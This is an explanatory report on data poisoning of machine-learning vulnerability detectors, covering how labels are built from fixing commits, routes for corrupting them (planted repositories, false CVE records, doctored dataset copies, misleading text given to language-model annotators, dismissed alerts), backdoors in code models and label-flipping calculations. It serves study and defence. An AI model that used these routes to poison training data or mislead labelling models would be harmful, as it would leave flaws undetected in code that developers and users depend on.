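# Data poisoning of vulnerability detectors and its effect on detection over time

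## What do vulnerability detectors learn from, and what is poisoning?

A vulnerability detector is a machine-learning model that takes source code, usually one function, and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. Developers can use the predictions to decide which code a person should review first. The model learns from examples, often tens of thousands of functions, each labeled "vulnerable" or "safe". Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker may want the detector to miss flaws in general, or only the few that the attacker plans to use. Detectors also get worse without an attacker, because software changes while the training examples stay the same. The two problems can look alike to a maintainer, because in both cases the detector misses the kind of vulnerable code it used to catch.

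### One function, yes or no

Most research treats detection as a classification problem with two possible answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Devign* (2019), give a typical formulation. Each example is a pair (cᵢ, yᵢ), where cᵢ is the source code of a function and yᵢ is 1 if the function is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. Training looks for the model f that minimises

Σᵢ L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ) + λω(f)

where L is a loss that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the recorded label, and λω(f) is a penalty that discourages overcomplicated models. The sum has no term for how the code behaves when it runs. Whatever the model learns about security at this stage comes through yᵢ, so a wrong label pushes it towards the wrong answer just as a correct label pushes it towards the right one.

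Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals, and found that 88% of them define the problem as deciding whether a function is vulnerable from its code alone. They think this is the wrong problem. Two of them examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable and concluded that 151 were, but had to look outside the function to tell in every one of those 151 cases. One of their examples divides by a number that the calling code supplies, and crashes if the number is zero, but the function's code doesn't show whether any caller passes zero. They then trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it scored about as well as the leading detectors. Detectors therefore probably get much of their score from patterns that happen to accompany the label. This matters for poisoning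 because the pattern an attacker plants is another of this kind.

### Where the labels come from

Labelling functions by hand is slow and needs expertise, so most large datasets derive their labels from repairs that developers have already made. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect vulnerability-fixing commits. A commit is a recorded change to a project's code, and a vulnerability-fixing commit is one that repairs a security flaw. Public sources such as the US National Vulnerability Database and Debian's security tracker point to many of them.
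2. Compare the code before and after each commit to see which functions changed.
3. Label the old version of every changed function "vulnerable".
4. Label the new version "safe", along with the functions that the commit left alone.

Vulnerable and safe examples may differ very little. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) reproduces a Linux kernel fix in which the old code passed `sizeof(rpl)`, the size of a pointer, instead of `sizeof(*rpl)`, the size of the data at that address. The mistake could corrupt the program's stack. Under the procedure above, the old function becomes a "vulnerable" example and the new one, which differs by a single asterisk, becomes a "safe" one.

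The third step assumes that a fixing commit changes only vulnerable functions, which is often untrue. Risse and colleagues point out that fixing a buffer overflow may require adding a size parameter to a function, and then every function that calls it has to change too. Those callers are labeled "vulnerable" although nothing was wrong with them. When Ding's and Risse's teams each checked a sample of the "vulnerable" labels in the Devign dataset by hand, both found that fewer than half were correct. The "safe" label is weak for a different reason, since for most functions it means only that nobody has reported a flaw there yet.

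Datasets also vary in where they get their safe examples. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) contrasts the two most popular datasets. Big-Vul takes the unmodified functions in the files that a fixing commit touched, so it has far more safe functions than vulnerable ones. Devign takes functions from commits that fix no vulnerability, and has nearly equal numbers of each.

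### The Devign dataset

Many of the poisoning experiments on detection use the Devign dataset. Zhou and colleagues built it by gathering commits from four large C projects and keeping those whose messages matched security-related keywords. Four security researchers then spent about 600 hours sorting the commits into ones that fix a vulnerability and ones that don't. Every function that a commit modified, in its version before the change, was given the commit's label. Later papers often describe the dataset as manually labelled without mentioning that people judged the commits and not the individual functions. The "safe" functions also come from commits with security-related messages, which makes them an unusual sample of ordinary code.

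The public release covers two of the four projects, the machine emulator QEMU and the video library FFmpeg, and contains 27,318 functions. Most researchers use the version in CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for code models. That version has fixed training, validation and test sets.

Papers disagree about the class balance. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, describe 54.2% of the functions as defective, whereas Lu and Lagaisse list 46% as vulnerable. Counts of the released data settle it. Coimbra, Reis and colleagues (2021), in *On using distributed representations of source code*, give them for each part:

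| Part | Vulnerable | Safe | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,018 | 11,836 | 45.8% |
| Validation | 1,187 | 1,545 | 43.4% |
| Test | 1,255 | 1,477 | 45.9% |
| All | 12,460 | 14,858 | 45.6% |

*A collection of datasets for software vulnerability detection* (2024) reports the same totals, in which the safe class makes up 54%. The figure of 54.2% is exactly the safe share of the training part, so Ye and colleagues seem to have swapped the two classes. Risse and colleagues correctly give the vulnerable class as the minority, but their figure of 47.9% does not match the released counts.

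A program that always answered "safe" would classify 54.1% of the Devign test set correctly. CodeBERT, a small language model for code that is common in the poisoning literature, scores 62.08% on the leaderboard that Coimbra and colleagues reproduce, and the best entry at the time scored 66.62%. The useful part of these scores is the eight to twelve points above the trivial answer. An attack that lowered CodeBERT's accuracy by four points would remove half of its margin over that baseline.

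### Measuring a detector

Five measures recur in the experiments. Accuracy is the share of all functions that the detector classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are truly vulnerable. Recall is the share of truly vulnerable functions that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe functions that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

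Vulnerable code is much rarer in real projects than in Devign. Lu and Lagaisse collected every function from the source files affected by 200 recent flaws in Linux and Chromium. Of those 13,326 functions, 263 were vulnerable, or about 2%, and even that sample covers only files known to contain a flaw. The invented example below uses the same proportion, with 20 vulnerable functions out of 1,000. The "before" column shows a detector working normally. The "after" column shows the same detector when it is more likely to classify functions as safe, as might happen if someone had relabelled vulnerable training examples.

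| | Before | After | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged (of 20) | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Safe functions flagged (of 980) | 49 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 24.6% | 28.6% | undefined |
| Recall | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| F1 | 37.6% | 33.3% | 0% |

Recall has halved, but accuracy has gone up. The detector misses eight more vulnerable functions but raises 29 fewer false alarms, and accuracy counts every error the same. Even if the false alarms had stayed at 49, accuracy would have fallen by less than one point, to 93.9%. F1 reflects the lost recall a little better, but it falls only from 37.6% to 33.3%.

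The original Devign experiments had a similar result. Zhou and colleagues built test sets in which 10% of the functions were vulnerable, and ran their model and Cppcheck, a conventional tool that analyses code without running it. On QEMU, the two had almost the same accuracy, 89.27% for the model and 89.21% for Cppcheck. But Cppcheck found none of the vulnerable functions, so its F1 was zero, while the model's was 41.12%.

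Ding and colleagues argue that F1 is also a poor guide because it does not reflect how much harm false alarms do when nearly all code is safe. They propose tuning the detector to keep its false-positive rate below a fixed limit, such as 0.5%, and then reporting the share of vulnerable functions it misses. In the example, that limit would allow four false alarms among the 980 safe functions. This measure is useful for studying poisoning because a detector cannot make up for missed flaws by flagging less.

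Accuracy is more informative on Devign, because nearly half the functions are vulnerable. The same fall in recall, from 80% to 40%, would lower accuracy there by about 18 points if false alarms stayed constant. Researchers who poison Devign and test on it may therefore see a drop in accuracy that a company scanning its whole codebase would not notice.

### Poisoning, label noise and drift

Data poisoning, as defined above, is deliberate. Label noise consists of wrong labels that nobody planted, such as those on non-vulnerable callers changed in a fixing commit. Drift is change over time in the code a detector analyses, or in what counts as vulnerable, that makes its training data less representative. All three can be present at once, and a single mislabelled function is not enough to tell whether the error was deliberate.

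Poisoning also differs from altering an input after training. An attacker can leave the model and its training data alone and instead rewrite the vulnerable code, for example by renaming variables or rearranging statements, until a detector trained on clean data misclassifies it. Cleaning the training set does not prevent this. A backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, involves changing both the training data and the later input. Ye and colleagues describe an attacker who first plants training examples that pair the pattern with a chosen label, and later adds the pattern to the code they want the detector to miss. The second step depends on the first, because the pattern would most likely not change the prediction of a model trained on clean data.

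Every measure in the table above compares the detector's predictions with test labels. If the test labels come from the same collection process as the training labels, the same corruption can affect both sets, and a prediction that reproduces a wrong label is scored as correct. Measuring recall accurately requires a trusted test set, meaning examples whose labels somebody has checked independently of the training pipeline.

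### Small classifiers and general language models

The term "vulnerability detector" covers two different kinds of system. The older kind is a small classifier. Researchers typically start with a model already trained on code from public repositories, such as CodeBERT (125 million parameters) or CodeT5 (220 million). They then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training, on labelled functions from a dataset like Devign. The resulting classifier takes one function and labels it as vulnerable or not vulnerable. If the dataset contains corrupted labels, the model trains directly on them during fine-tuning.

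The newer kind of detector is a general language model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, that a developer directs to review code. It usually works as an agent. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe a loop in which the model observes the current state, takes an action such as running a scanner, and uses the result to choose the next action. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) explains that, unlike a classifier that labels a fixed fragment of code, an agent can investigate a whole repository, follow data from one function to another, run tests, and report a flaw's type and location. The agent therefore has access to the outside context that Risse and colleagues found missing from the function-level task.

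Evidence from 2026 suggests that general models are what find flaws in practice. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed published results on real software and found that agents built on language models now discover, confirm and patch vulnerabilities without human intervention. They also examined the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, where between 2.4% and 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder. That is presumably an undercount, since finders need not credit their tools. Commercial products also take this approach, including Claude Code Security, which Anthropic launched as a limited research preview on February 20, according to VentureBeat. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that, on 265 known vulnerabilities, two general-purpose agents had higher recall than five specialised detectors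 built on language models and four conventional analysis tools, although the agents still raised false alarms. These sources do not survey what development teams run, and some teams may well still rely on a small classifier, for instance because it takes little enough compute to run on every change.

Most poisoning experiments on detection, however, have attacked the small classifiers. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) names CodeBERT and CodeT5 as the two models widely used in research on backdoors in code models generally, and *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) counts Devign among the standard datasets. Ye and colleagues also include StarCoder, with 3 billion parameters, but they fine-tune it on labelled examples like the others. The results apply most directly to a team that trains its own detector on labelled functions. A general model that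 reviews code on instruction has no such fine-tuning stage, so a flipped label in Devign would affect it only if someone fine-tuned it on that data or if the dataset was in its original training text, where it would be a tiny fraction of the total.

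## How can an attacker reach the training labels?

A team that trains its own detector usually takes the functions and their labels from the public record of open-source development. Outsiders can add to much of that record, since anyone can publish code on GitHub or report a vulnerability. An attacker therefore doesn't have to break into the team's computers. Whether they can get enough examples into the training set depends mostly on how the team selects its data.

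### From a repository to a training set

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANVUL*, describe a pipeline that they built to reduce wrong labels, so it is stricter than most. It has five steps:

1. Copy the history of 127,063 GitHub repositories, which came to 5,352,105 commits.
2. Search for commits whose messages suggest a security fix. This left 43,029 changes to individual functions.
3. Discard changes to test code, using file and function names to recognise it.
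4. Give each remaining change to a language model, along with the commit message and the other functions changed in the same commit. The model rates from 0 to 4 how clearly the change fixes a vulnerability.
5. Keep the changes that score at least 3, of which there were 8,203.

They also checked a sample of 487 changes by hand. Only 28.7% were genuine vulnerability fixes, compared with 90.6% of the changes that scored 3 or more.

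Whoever writes a commit also writes its message, names and code, which are nearly everything that these steps use. It is particularly easy to make the keyword search mislabel a commit, and developers do it by accident. One commit in the data changed the rules of a computer game about besieging towns, and the search counted it as a security fix because its message contained the word "attack".

The table lists seven places where an outsider can act, some in this pipeline and some in other ways of collecting data.

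| Route | Access needed | Control over code | Control over label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a repository | An account, and a collector who includes the repository | Full | Strong, through the commit message and the order of versions |
| Contributing to an established project | A maintainer's approval | Partial | Partial, through the message and the choice of functions to change |
| Vulnerability records | A report or edit that the catalogue accepts | None | Strong for the functions in the linked fix |
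| Copies of public datasets | A download source that the team trusts | Full | Full |
| Automatic labelling tools | A way to get examples to the tool | Full over those examples | Indirect |
| Language models as annotators | The same as for publishing or contributing | Full or partial | Indirect, through the text given to the model |
| Dismissed alerts | A user account whose feedback goes into retraining | None, except over the user's own code | Direct |

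The research literature most often describes attackers reaching the labels by publishing a repository. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which concerns models that describe code in plain English, gives a typical account in which the attacker uploads code, makes the repository look popular so that dataset builders collect it, and waits. Labels usually depend on which version of the code came before the fix, so someone who writes both versions and the commit message has a lot of control over which code gets which label. A check like the one in step 4 makes this harder because the change has to look like a real fix.

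A maintainer has to approve contributions to other people's projects, but maintainers check whether a change works and is safe to merge, and have no reason to consider what label each function will get in a dataset. Real fixes also often include unrelated changes. Li and colleagues show one from the ThingsBoard project that fixed a vulnerability in a web interface and also removed unused imports, corrected a licence notice and added tests. A contributor could therefore change safe functions as part of a fix without attracting attention, and a simple pipeline would label them "vulnerable". Getting vulnerable code accepted so that it will be labelled "safe" is much harder, at least if the reviewer is competent.

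An attacker can corrupt training labels by filing false vulnerability records, without changing any code. In August 2023 the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, learned from a message to their mailing list that someone had published a CVE record about it. daniel.haxx.se's *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) says they could not tell who had filed it. The project's own notice, *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), attributes the record to "incompetence or malice" and says that MITRE, which runs the CVE list, refused to withdraw it. More than a hundred such records appeared on the same day. Open Source Watch (2023) quotes a security executive, Dan Lorenc, who guessed that someone had used a script to search old commit messages for phrases like "buffer overflow". The records linked to real bug reports or patches, so a dataset builder who followed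 the links would have labelled the old code "vulnerable".

Vulnerability catalogues do have some checks. Anyone can suggest edits to any part of an entry in GitHub's advisory database, but GitHub (2022) says its security researchers review every change. The US National Vulnerability Database now analyses fewer records than it did, although that analysis did not necessarily test whether a flaw existed. NIST (2026), which runs the database, reported that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since April 2026, it has added details such as severity scores only to records that meet certain criteria, and it no longer reanalyses every modified record.

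A doctored copy of a dataset gives the attacker the most control, since they can change any function and any label, but getting the team to download it is difficult. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, describes one method. Some large datasets consist of files spread over many web domains, and when a domain's registration lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve different files from the same address. A team can defend itself by checking its download against the original publisher's checksum, if there is one.

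Language models that label training data are a newer target. The CleanVul pipeline includes the commit message in the model's prompt, so an attacker could influence the score with a misleading message or with text that the model treats as an instruction. The hand check used ordinary commits, so it doesn't measure this risk. The best annotator that Li and colleagues tried was GPT-4, which is now old. Current models are probably harder to mislead and can examine the rest of the repository, but their input would still include text supplied by a possible attacker.

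An attacker can change training labels by dismissing alerts only if the detector's developer uses users' responses as training data. Marking a correct warning as a false alarm then labels vulnerable code as "safe". The attacker needs an account with permission to dismiss alerts, which an employee or a customer may well have.

Most of these routes make it easier to get safe code labelled "vulnerable" than the reverse. False "vulnerable" labels may produce false alarms, and enough of those could persuade developers to ignore the detector. But an attacker who wants the detector to miss a flaw needs vulnerable code labelled "safe". Since "safe" is the default label, an attacker who knows of an unreported flaw can help keep the code mislabelled by not reporting it.

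### When antivirus verdicts are the labels

The closest thing to a full test of such an attack comes from malware detection. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attack models that classify Windows programs as malicious or benign. Developers often use VirusTotal, a service that scans files with more than 70 antivirus engines, to label the programs they train these models on. A file counts as malware if enough engines flag it. Anyone can submit files, and paying users can collect submitted files along with their verdicts.

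Antivirus engines rely heavily on short byte patterns taken from known malware, while a machine-learning detector bases its prediction on features of the whole program. An attacker can therefore alter a few bytes to reverse the antivirus verdict while barely changing the features the detector uses. If a developer labels the altered file with that verdict and trains on it, the detector learns the wrong label for a program very close to the original.

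Yang and colleagues started with 241,070 programs, half of them malware, and set aside 70% for training. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets, all of which the clean detectors classified correctly. They ran 13 antivirus engines on their own machines and counted a program as harmless only if all 13 passed it. For each target, they made an altered version that this method labelled wrongly. They then added many slightly different copies of each altered version to the training data with the wrong label, retrained eight detectors from scratch, and tested them on the original targets.

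| Poisoned copies per target | Share of training data, per target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Targets misclassified, average of eight detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 92.08% |

The abstract pairs the 92.08% with a poisoning budget of 0.06% per target, but 3.7% of the detectors' training data in that experiment was poisoned. Separate evidence for the 0.06% figure comes from only two programs, the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software, each attacked alone. All eight detectors misclassified both programs when the attack used 100 copies, and half still classified WannaCry as harmless when it used five.

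Ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack, because the detectors' average F1 on clean test data was 97.43% before poisoning and fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also tried six published defences, and the attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time against the most effective one.

On the real VirusTotal, altering 30 harmless programs raised their average number of detections from zero to 25.9, well above the ten or so that developers commonly take as proof of malware. Altering 30 malware samples lowered their average from 52.4 to 29.4, so they would still have counted as malware. The more dangerous attack, getting malware labelled "harmless", therefore worked only against the 13 local engines. The study also doesn't show that poisoned files would reach anyone's training data, because Yang and colleagues put them there themselves. They acknowledge that a real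 pipeline might remove duplicates, check where files came from or scan them again later.

An earlier study, *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), had the same gap. They hid small pieces of known malware in 160 harmless Android apps and uploaded them to VirusTotal, which flagged every one. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps repackaged without the malware, and no engine flagged any. This is good evidence that outsiders can change the labels. In a simulation of the effect on training, five mislabelled variants of the TikTok app among about 32,000 training examples could make a detector flag the real app.

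Part of this carries over to source code. The attack works because the labeller and the detector use different information, and with source code the difference is, if anything, larger. The label may depend on a commit message or a vulnerability record, neither of which is an input to a function-level detector, so an attacker could change the label without changing the code.

Other parts of the malware attack would be harder to repeat on vulnerability datasets. VirusTotal returns a verdict on any file within minutes, so an attacker can keep adjusting the file until the label changes. No public service does this for labels derived from commits, although an attacker could run a published pipeline such as CleanVul's themselves. The poisoned programs also didn't need to work, whereas a contribution to an established project has to pass review. A hundred nearly identical functions would be conspicuous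 in a dataset of a few thousand, and a routine search for duplicates might remove them.

The percentages also depend on the size of the dataset. A hundred copies were 0.06% of the data in the malware experiment, but would be almost 0.5% of Devign's training set. Vulnerability detectors are also far less accurate than malware detectors, so a particular flaw may go undetected without any poisoning.

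### How realistic is the assumed access?

Papers on poisoning code models mostly agree on what the attacker can do. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), the attacker adds samples to the training data but has no access to the model's architecture or parameters. In *MT4DP* (2025), which covers code search models, the attacker can only poison open-source code that trainers later collect. The attacker in *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* is similar, but may also redistribute a poisoned dataset.

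It is reasonable, even cautious, to assume that the attacker does not know the model, since so many researchers start from the same few public models. The assumption about how much data the attacker can poison is more doubtful. Experiments often poison a few per cent of the training set, with little explanation of how an attacker would insert those examples. The next table converts the percentages into numbers of functions for four datasets. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, and SVEN is a small dataset that its makers checked by hand.

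| Dataset | How functions get in | Size | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Keyword search in chosen projects, then people sort the commits | 27,318 functions | 273 | 1,366 |
| SVEN | People examine the changes | 803 changed functions | 8 | 40 |
| PrimeVul | The function matches a description in the National Vulnerability Database | 6,968 changed functions | 70 | 348 |
| CleanVul | Keyword search across GitHub, then a language model scores the changes | 8,203 changed functions | 82 | 410 |

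For Devign, the assumption is unrealistic unless the attacker can supply the copy of the dataset used for training. To poison 1% of the public release, an attacker would have needed to get 273 functions into accepted changes to QEMU or FFmpeg, and the commits would also have had to pass review by four security researchers. The dataset dates from 2019, so new commits can no longer enter it. Experiments on Devign can still show how a model responds to poisoned data, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an outsider could have put it there.

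An attacker would need only eight functions to poison 1% of SVEN, but a person looked at each change. PrimeVul, which is in between, accepts a function as vulnerable if the database's description names it, or if it was the only function changed in a file that the description mentions. Seventy false records is not an unrealistic number after the events of August 2023, but they would have to concern C or C++ code and link to suitable commits. They would also mainly produce false "vulnerable" labels.

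Poisoning a few per cent of a dataset looks feasible if the dataset is scraped from all of GitHub. One commit can change many functions, so 82 functions might take only a handful of commits in repositories that the attacker owns. Most candidates fail the scoring step, since only 19% of CleanVul's reached a score of 3, but an attacker can submit more. Collecting only from popular or long-established repositories would make this much harder. A team that scrapes new commits for every retraining is probably the most exposed, because the attacker gets repeated chances.

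Researchers may also be neglecting the attacks that take less effort. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 papers and defines a poisoned sample as one that contains a pattern designed by the attacker. A false vulnerability record adds no pattern to the code, so it falls outside this definition even though it can put a wrong label into the training set.

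### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented cases of planted labels in security data come from the antivirus industry, and most predate the current research. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program began to quarantine harmless printer software. Reuters reported in 2015 that somebody had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate file, and that the original looked so similar that Microsoft's program treated it as dangerous. Over the following months, Microsoft found thousands of good files altered this way. The antivirus company AVG described waves of bad samples over about four years. Yang and colleagues did something very similar to trained detectors.

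Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Two anonymous former Kaspersky Lab employees told Reuters that the company had run such a campaign against competitors. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false", and Reuters had no evidence connecting the company to the printer incident.

Kaspersky did openly run a smaller experiment, publicised in 2010, in which it reported ten harmless files to VirusTotal as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them. The head of a rival firm, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company saw a similar result when it sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of all products did a week later. Agreement between labelling sources is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct if the sources copy from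 one another, as vulnerability databases do when they import each other's records.

The "VirusTotal Poisoning" case is often listed as a real attack on machine learning. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, researchers at McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to someone who had used a tool to generate many mutated versions of a single file. Some of the mutants wouldn't run, but they still got the family's label. An earlier write-up, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that the samples poisoned the data used by machine-learning models. Neither source measures any model before and after, so the case shows that odd data entered a shared source but doesn't prove that it damaged a model.

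For dismissed alerts, the nearest parallel is spam filtering. Reese and colleagues mention attempts to shift Gmail's spam classifier gradually until it let unwanted messages through. They also report that, as of January 2026, backdoors (hidden triggers) "are not currently being seen in the wild".

Nobody is publicly known to have deliberately poisoned the labels of a vulnerability detector. The false CVE records of 2023 come closest, but nobody has shown that they were malicious or that they ended up in a training set. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Small trained classifiers may not be worth attacking if few companies depend on them. But a successful attack would also be hard to notice, because a few dozen planted labels would look much like the many wrong ones already in datasets such as Devign.

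## How much mislabelling does it take to weaken detection overall?

An attacker who wants a detector to miss flaws in general can use label flipping, which changes the labels but not the code. How many labels this takes depends heavily on which ones the attacker changes. Relabelling vulnerable functions as safe makes the detector less likely to flag anything, and a short calculation gives the point at which it stops flagging altogether.

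### How relabelling moves the threshold

Suppose a group of functions look the same to a detector, and a share p of them are truly vulnerable. If the labels are correct and the detector learns well, it gives each of these functions a probability p of being vulnerable. By default, detectors flag a function when that probability is above one half.

Now suppose an attacker picks a share r of all the vulnerable training examples at random and relabels them "safe". The share of the group still labelled "vulnerable" is (1 − r)p, so this is the probability that the model learns. It flags the group only if

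(1 − r)p > 1/2, that is, p > 1/(2(1 − r)).

With r = 0.2, the detector flags a function only if its true probability of being vulnerable is above 0.625. With r = 0.5, that probability would have to be above 1, which is impossible, so the detector flags nothing.

The invented example below has five groups of 100 functions. The figures in the upper rows are the probabilities that the model learns.

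| Truly vulnerable, of 100 | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 55 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| **Recall** | 84% | 63% | 35% | 0% |
| **Accuracy** | 75% | 73% | 65% | 49% |

At r = 0.2, recall has dropped by more than 20 points but accuracy by only two. The detector first starts missing the vulnerable functions it was least sure about, and vulnerability detectors are unsure about many functions. In *When in Doubt Throw It Out*, Gong and Massacci (2025) trained a detector on QEMU functions from Devign. It gave held-out functions labelled "vulnerable" an average probability of 0.682 of being vulnerable. If that figure were an accurate probability, relabelling 27% of the vulnerable examples would be enough to lower it to one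 half.

The share r is measured against vulnerable examples only, so it can be much larger than the poisoning rate, which is measured against all examples. Relabelling half of the vulnerable functions in Devign's training set changes 5,009 labels, or 23% of the set. The *DIVERSEVUL* dataset (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) has 18,945 vulnerable functions and 330,492 safe ones, so relabelling half of its vulnerable functions changes 9,473 labels, or only 2.7% of the data.

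False "vulnerable" labels, which are easier for an outsider to plant, have the opposite effect. If the attacker relabels a share s of the safe examples, the model learns p + s(1 − p), and the threshold falls to (1 − 2s)/(2(1 − s)). With s = 0.2, the detector flags any function whose true probability of being vulnerable is above 0.375. This takes many false labels when most code is safe. In DiverseVul, the attacker would have to relabel about 66,000 functions, compared with 3,789 for r = 0.2.

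If the attacker flips the same share of labels in both classes, and that share is below one half, the threshold does not move. The learned probabilities all move towards one half, but none crosses it. Flipping ten thousand labels across both classes may therefore do less harm than flipping a few thousand in only one class.

All of this assumes that the attacker chooses examples at random, that the model learns the resulting probabilities well, and that nobody adjusts the threshold. Random relabelling multiplies every probability by the same number, so the detector still ranks functions in the right order, and a team that knew r could undo the attack by flagging every function with a predicted probability above (1 − r)/2. Giving vulnerable examples more weight in training has a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues did this to correct for the shortage of vulnerable code, one detector's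 recall rose from 42% to 61%, and its false-positive rate rose from 3.9% to 8.0%.

Real models do not learn the probabilities perfectly. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which deep networks learned completely random labels with no training errors, then failed on new data. A network that memorises flipped labels in this way may also get the ranking wrong, in which case moving the threshold does not fully repair the detector. An attacker can also select which labels to flip rather than flip at random, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites work showing that carefully chosen flips can damage even a classifier whose training method was designed to resist them.

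Something like the extreme case has happened by accident. The D2A dataset takes its labels from a conventional analysis tool and treats a warning that disappears after a commit as a sign that the commit fixed a vulnerability. Some identical functions ended up with both labels. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) reports that a model trained on this data classified everything as safe, giving a recall of zero. With consistent labels, recall was 0.599. The explanation is probably the one above, since a model learns a probability of vulnerability below one half for a function with more "safe" copies than "vulnerable" ones.

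### Label-flipping experiments

González-Manzano and Garcia-Alfaro (2025) report the most direct test on vulnerability detection in *On the Resilience of Traditional AI Algorithms Toward Poisoning Attacks*. They trained older machine-learning algorithms on simple features of C#, C/C++ and PHP code, a combination fast enough for a first sorting of possible flaws. Detection worsened markedly once more than 20% of the data was false, though less in PHP than in the other languages. Some of the most common weakness types were affected at lower rates of false data.

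The study covers attacks that rename functions or insert dead code (code that never affects the program's result) as well as flipped labels, so the 20% is not a limit for flipped labels alone. It is also weak evidence about CodeBERT and similar models. Among the older algorithms, the most resilient varied by language. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines held up best in C# and C/C++, and a small neural network did in PHP.

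For pre-trained models, the best figures come from a different task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, used 75,000 Java programs sorted into 250 classes by the programming exercise they solve. They gave some training programs a wrong label, either drawn at random from the other 249 classes or always the next class in the list. The test labels stayed correct. The table shows the accuracy of CodeBERT and of an LSTM, an older type of network with 7 million parameters and no pre-training.

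| Wrong training labels | CodeBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.05% | 93.04% |
| 20%, random class | 97.26% | 82.88% |
| 50%, random class | 96.05% | 56.57% |
| 20%, next class | 96.05% | 77.59% |
| 40%, next class | 85.58% | 56.32% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that large pre-trained models are highly robust to wrong labels. One reason may be that these models stay accurate for longer during training. When half the labels were random, the LSTM's accuracy on held-out programs peaked after about 15 passes through the data and then fell as the model memorised the errors. The pre-trained CodeBERT reached its best accuracy early and stayed near it for many passes.

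This conclusion probably does not extend to vulnerability detection. With 50% random noise, each wrong class receives only about 0.2% of an exercise's programs, so the correct label is still by far the most common. A vulnerability detector has only two classes, so every mislabelled example receives the same wrong label as the others of its class. Flipping half of all labels at random would therefore remove any information the detector could learn from them.

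The rows for the next class are a better guide, but they still overstate how much mislabelling a detector can tolerate. In those rows, 40% of an exercise's programs have the same wrong label and 60% have the right one. That majority is enough for a model that can recognise almost every program (p close to 1 in the calculation above). CodeBERT classifies only 62% of Devign functions correctly, so many of those functions must be much nearer the threshold, and fewer flips would push them across it.

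Image classifiers also differ in how much accuracy they lose when training data is mislabelled. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly changed 20% of the labels on pictures of handwritten digits. Logistic regression lost seven percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one. A linear support vector machine lost five, although support vector machines were among the most resilient algorithms for C# and C/C++ code. A result for one algorithm on one dataset is therefore a poor basis for a general limit on how much mislabelling is safe.

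### How many labels are already wrong

Automatic collection already produces some wrong labels, and an attacker adds more. Three groups of researchers have checked samples of functions labelled "vulnerable" by hand to see how many of the labels were right.

| Dataset | *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* | Chen and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | – | 47% |
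| Big-Vul | 54.3% | 25% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | 65% |
| CVEfixes | – | 51.7% | – |
| CrossVul | – | 47.8% | – |
| D2A | 28.6% | – | – |

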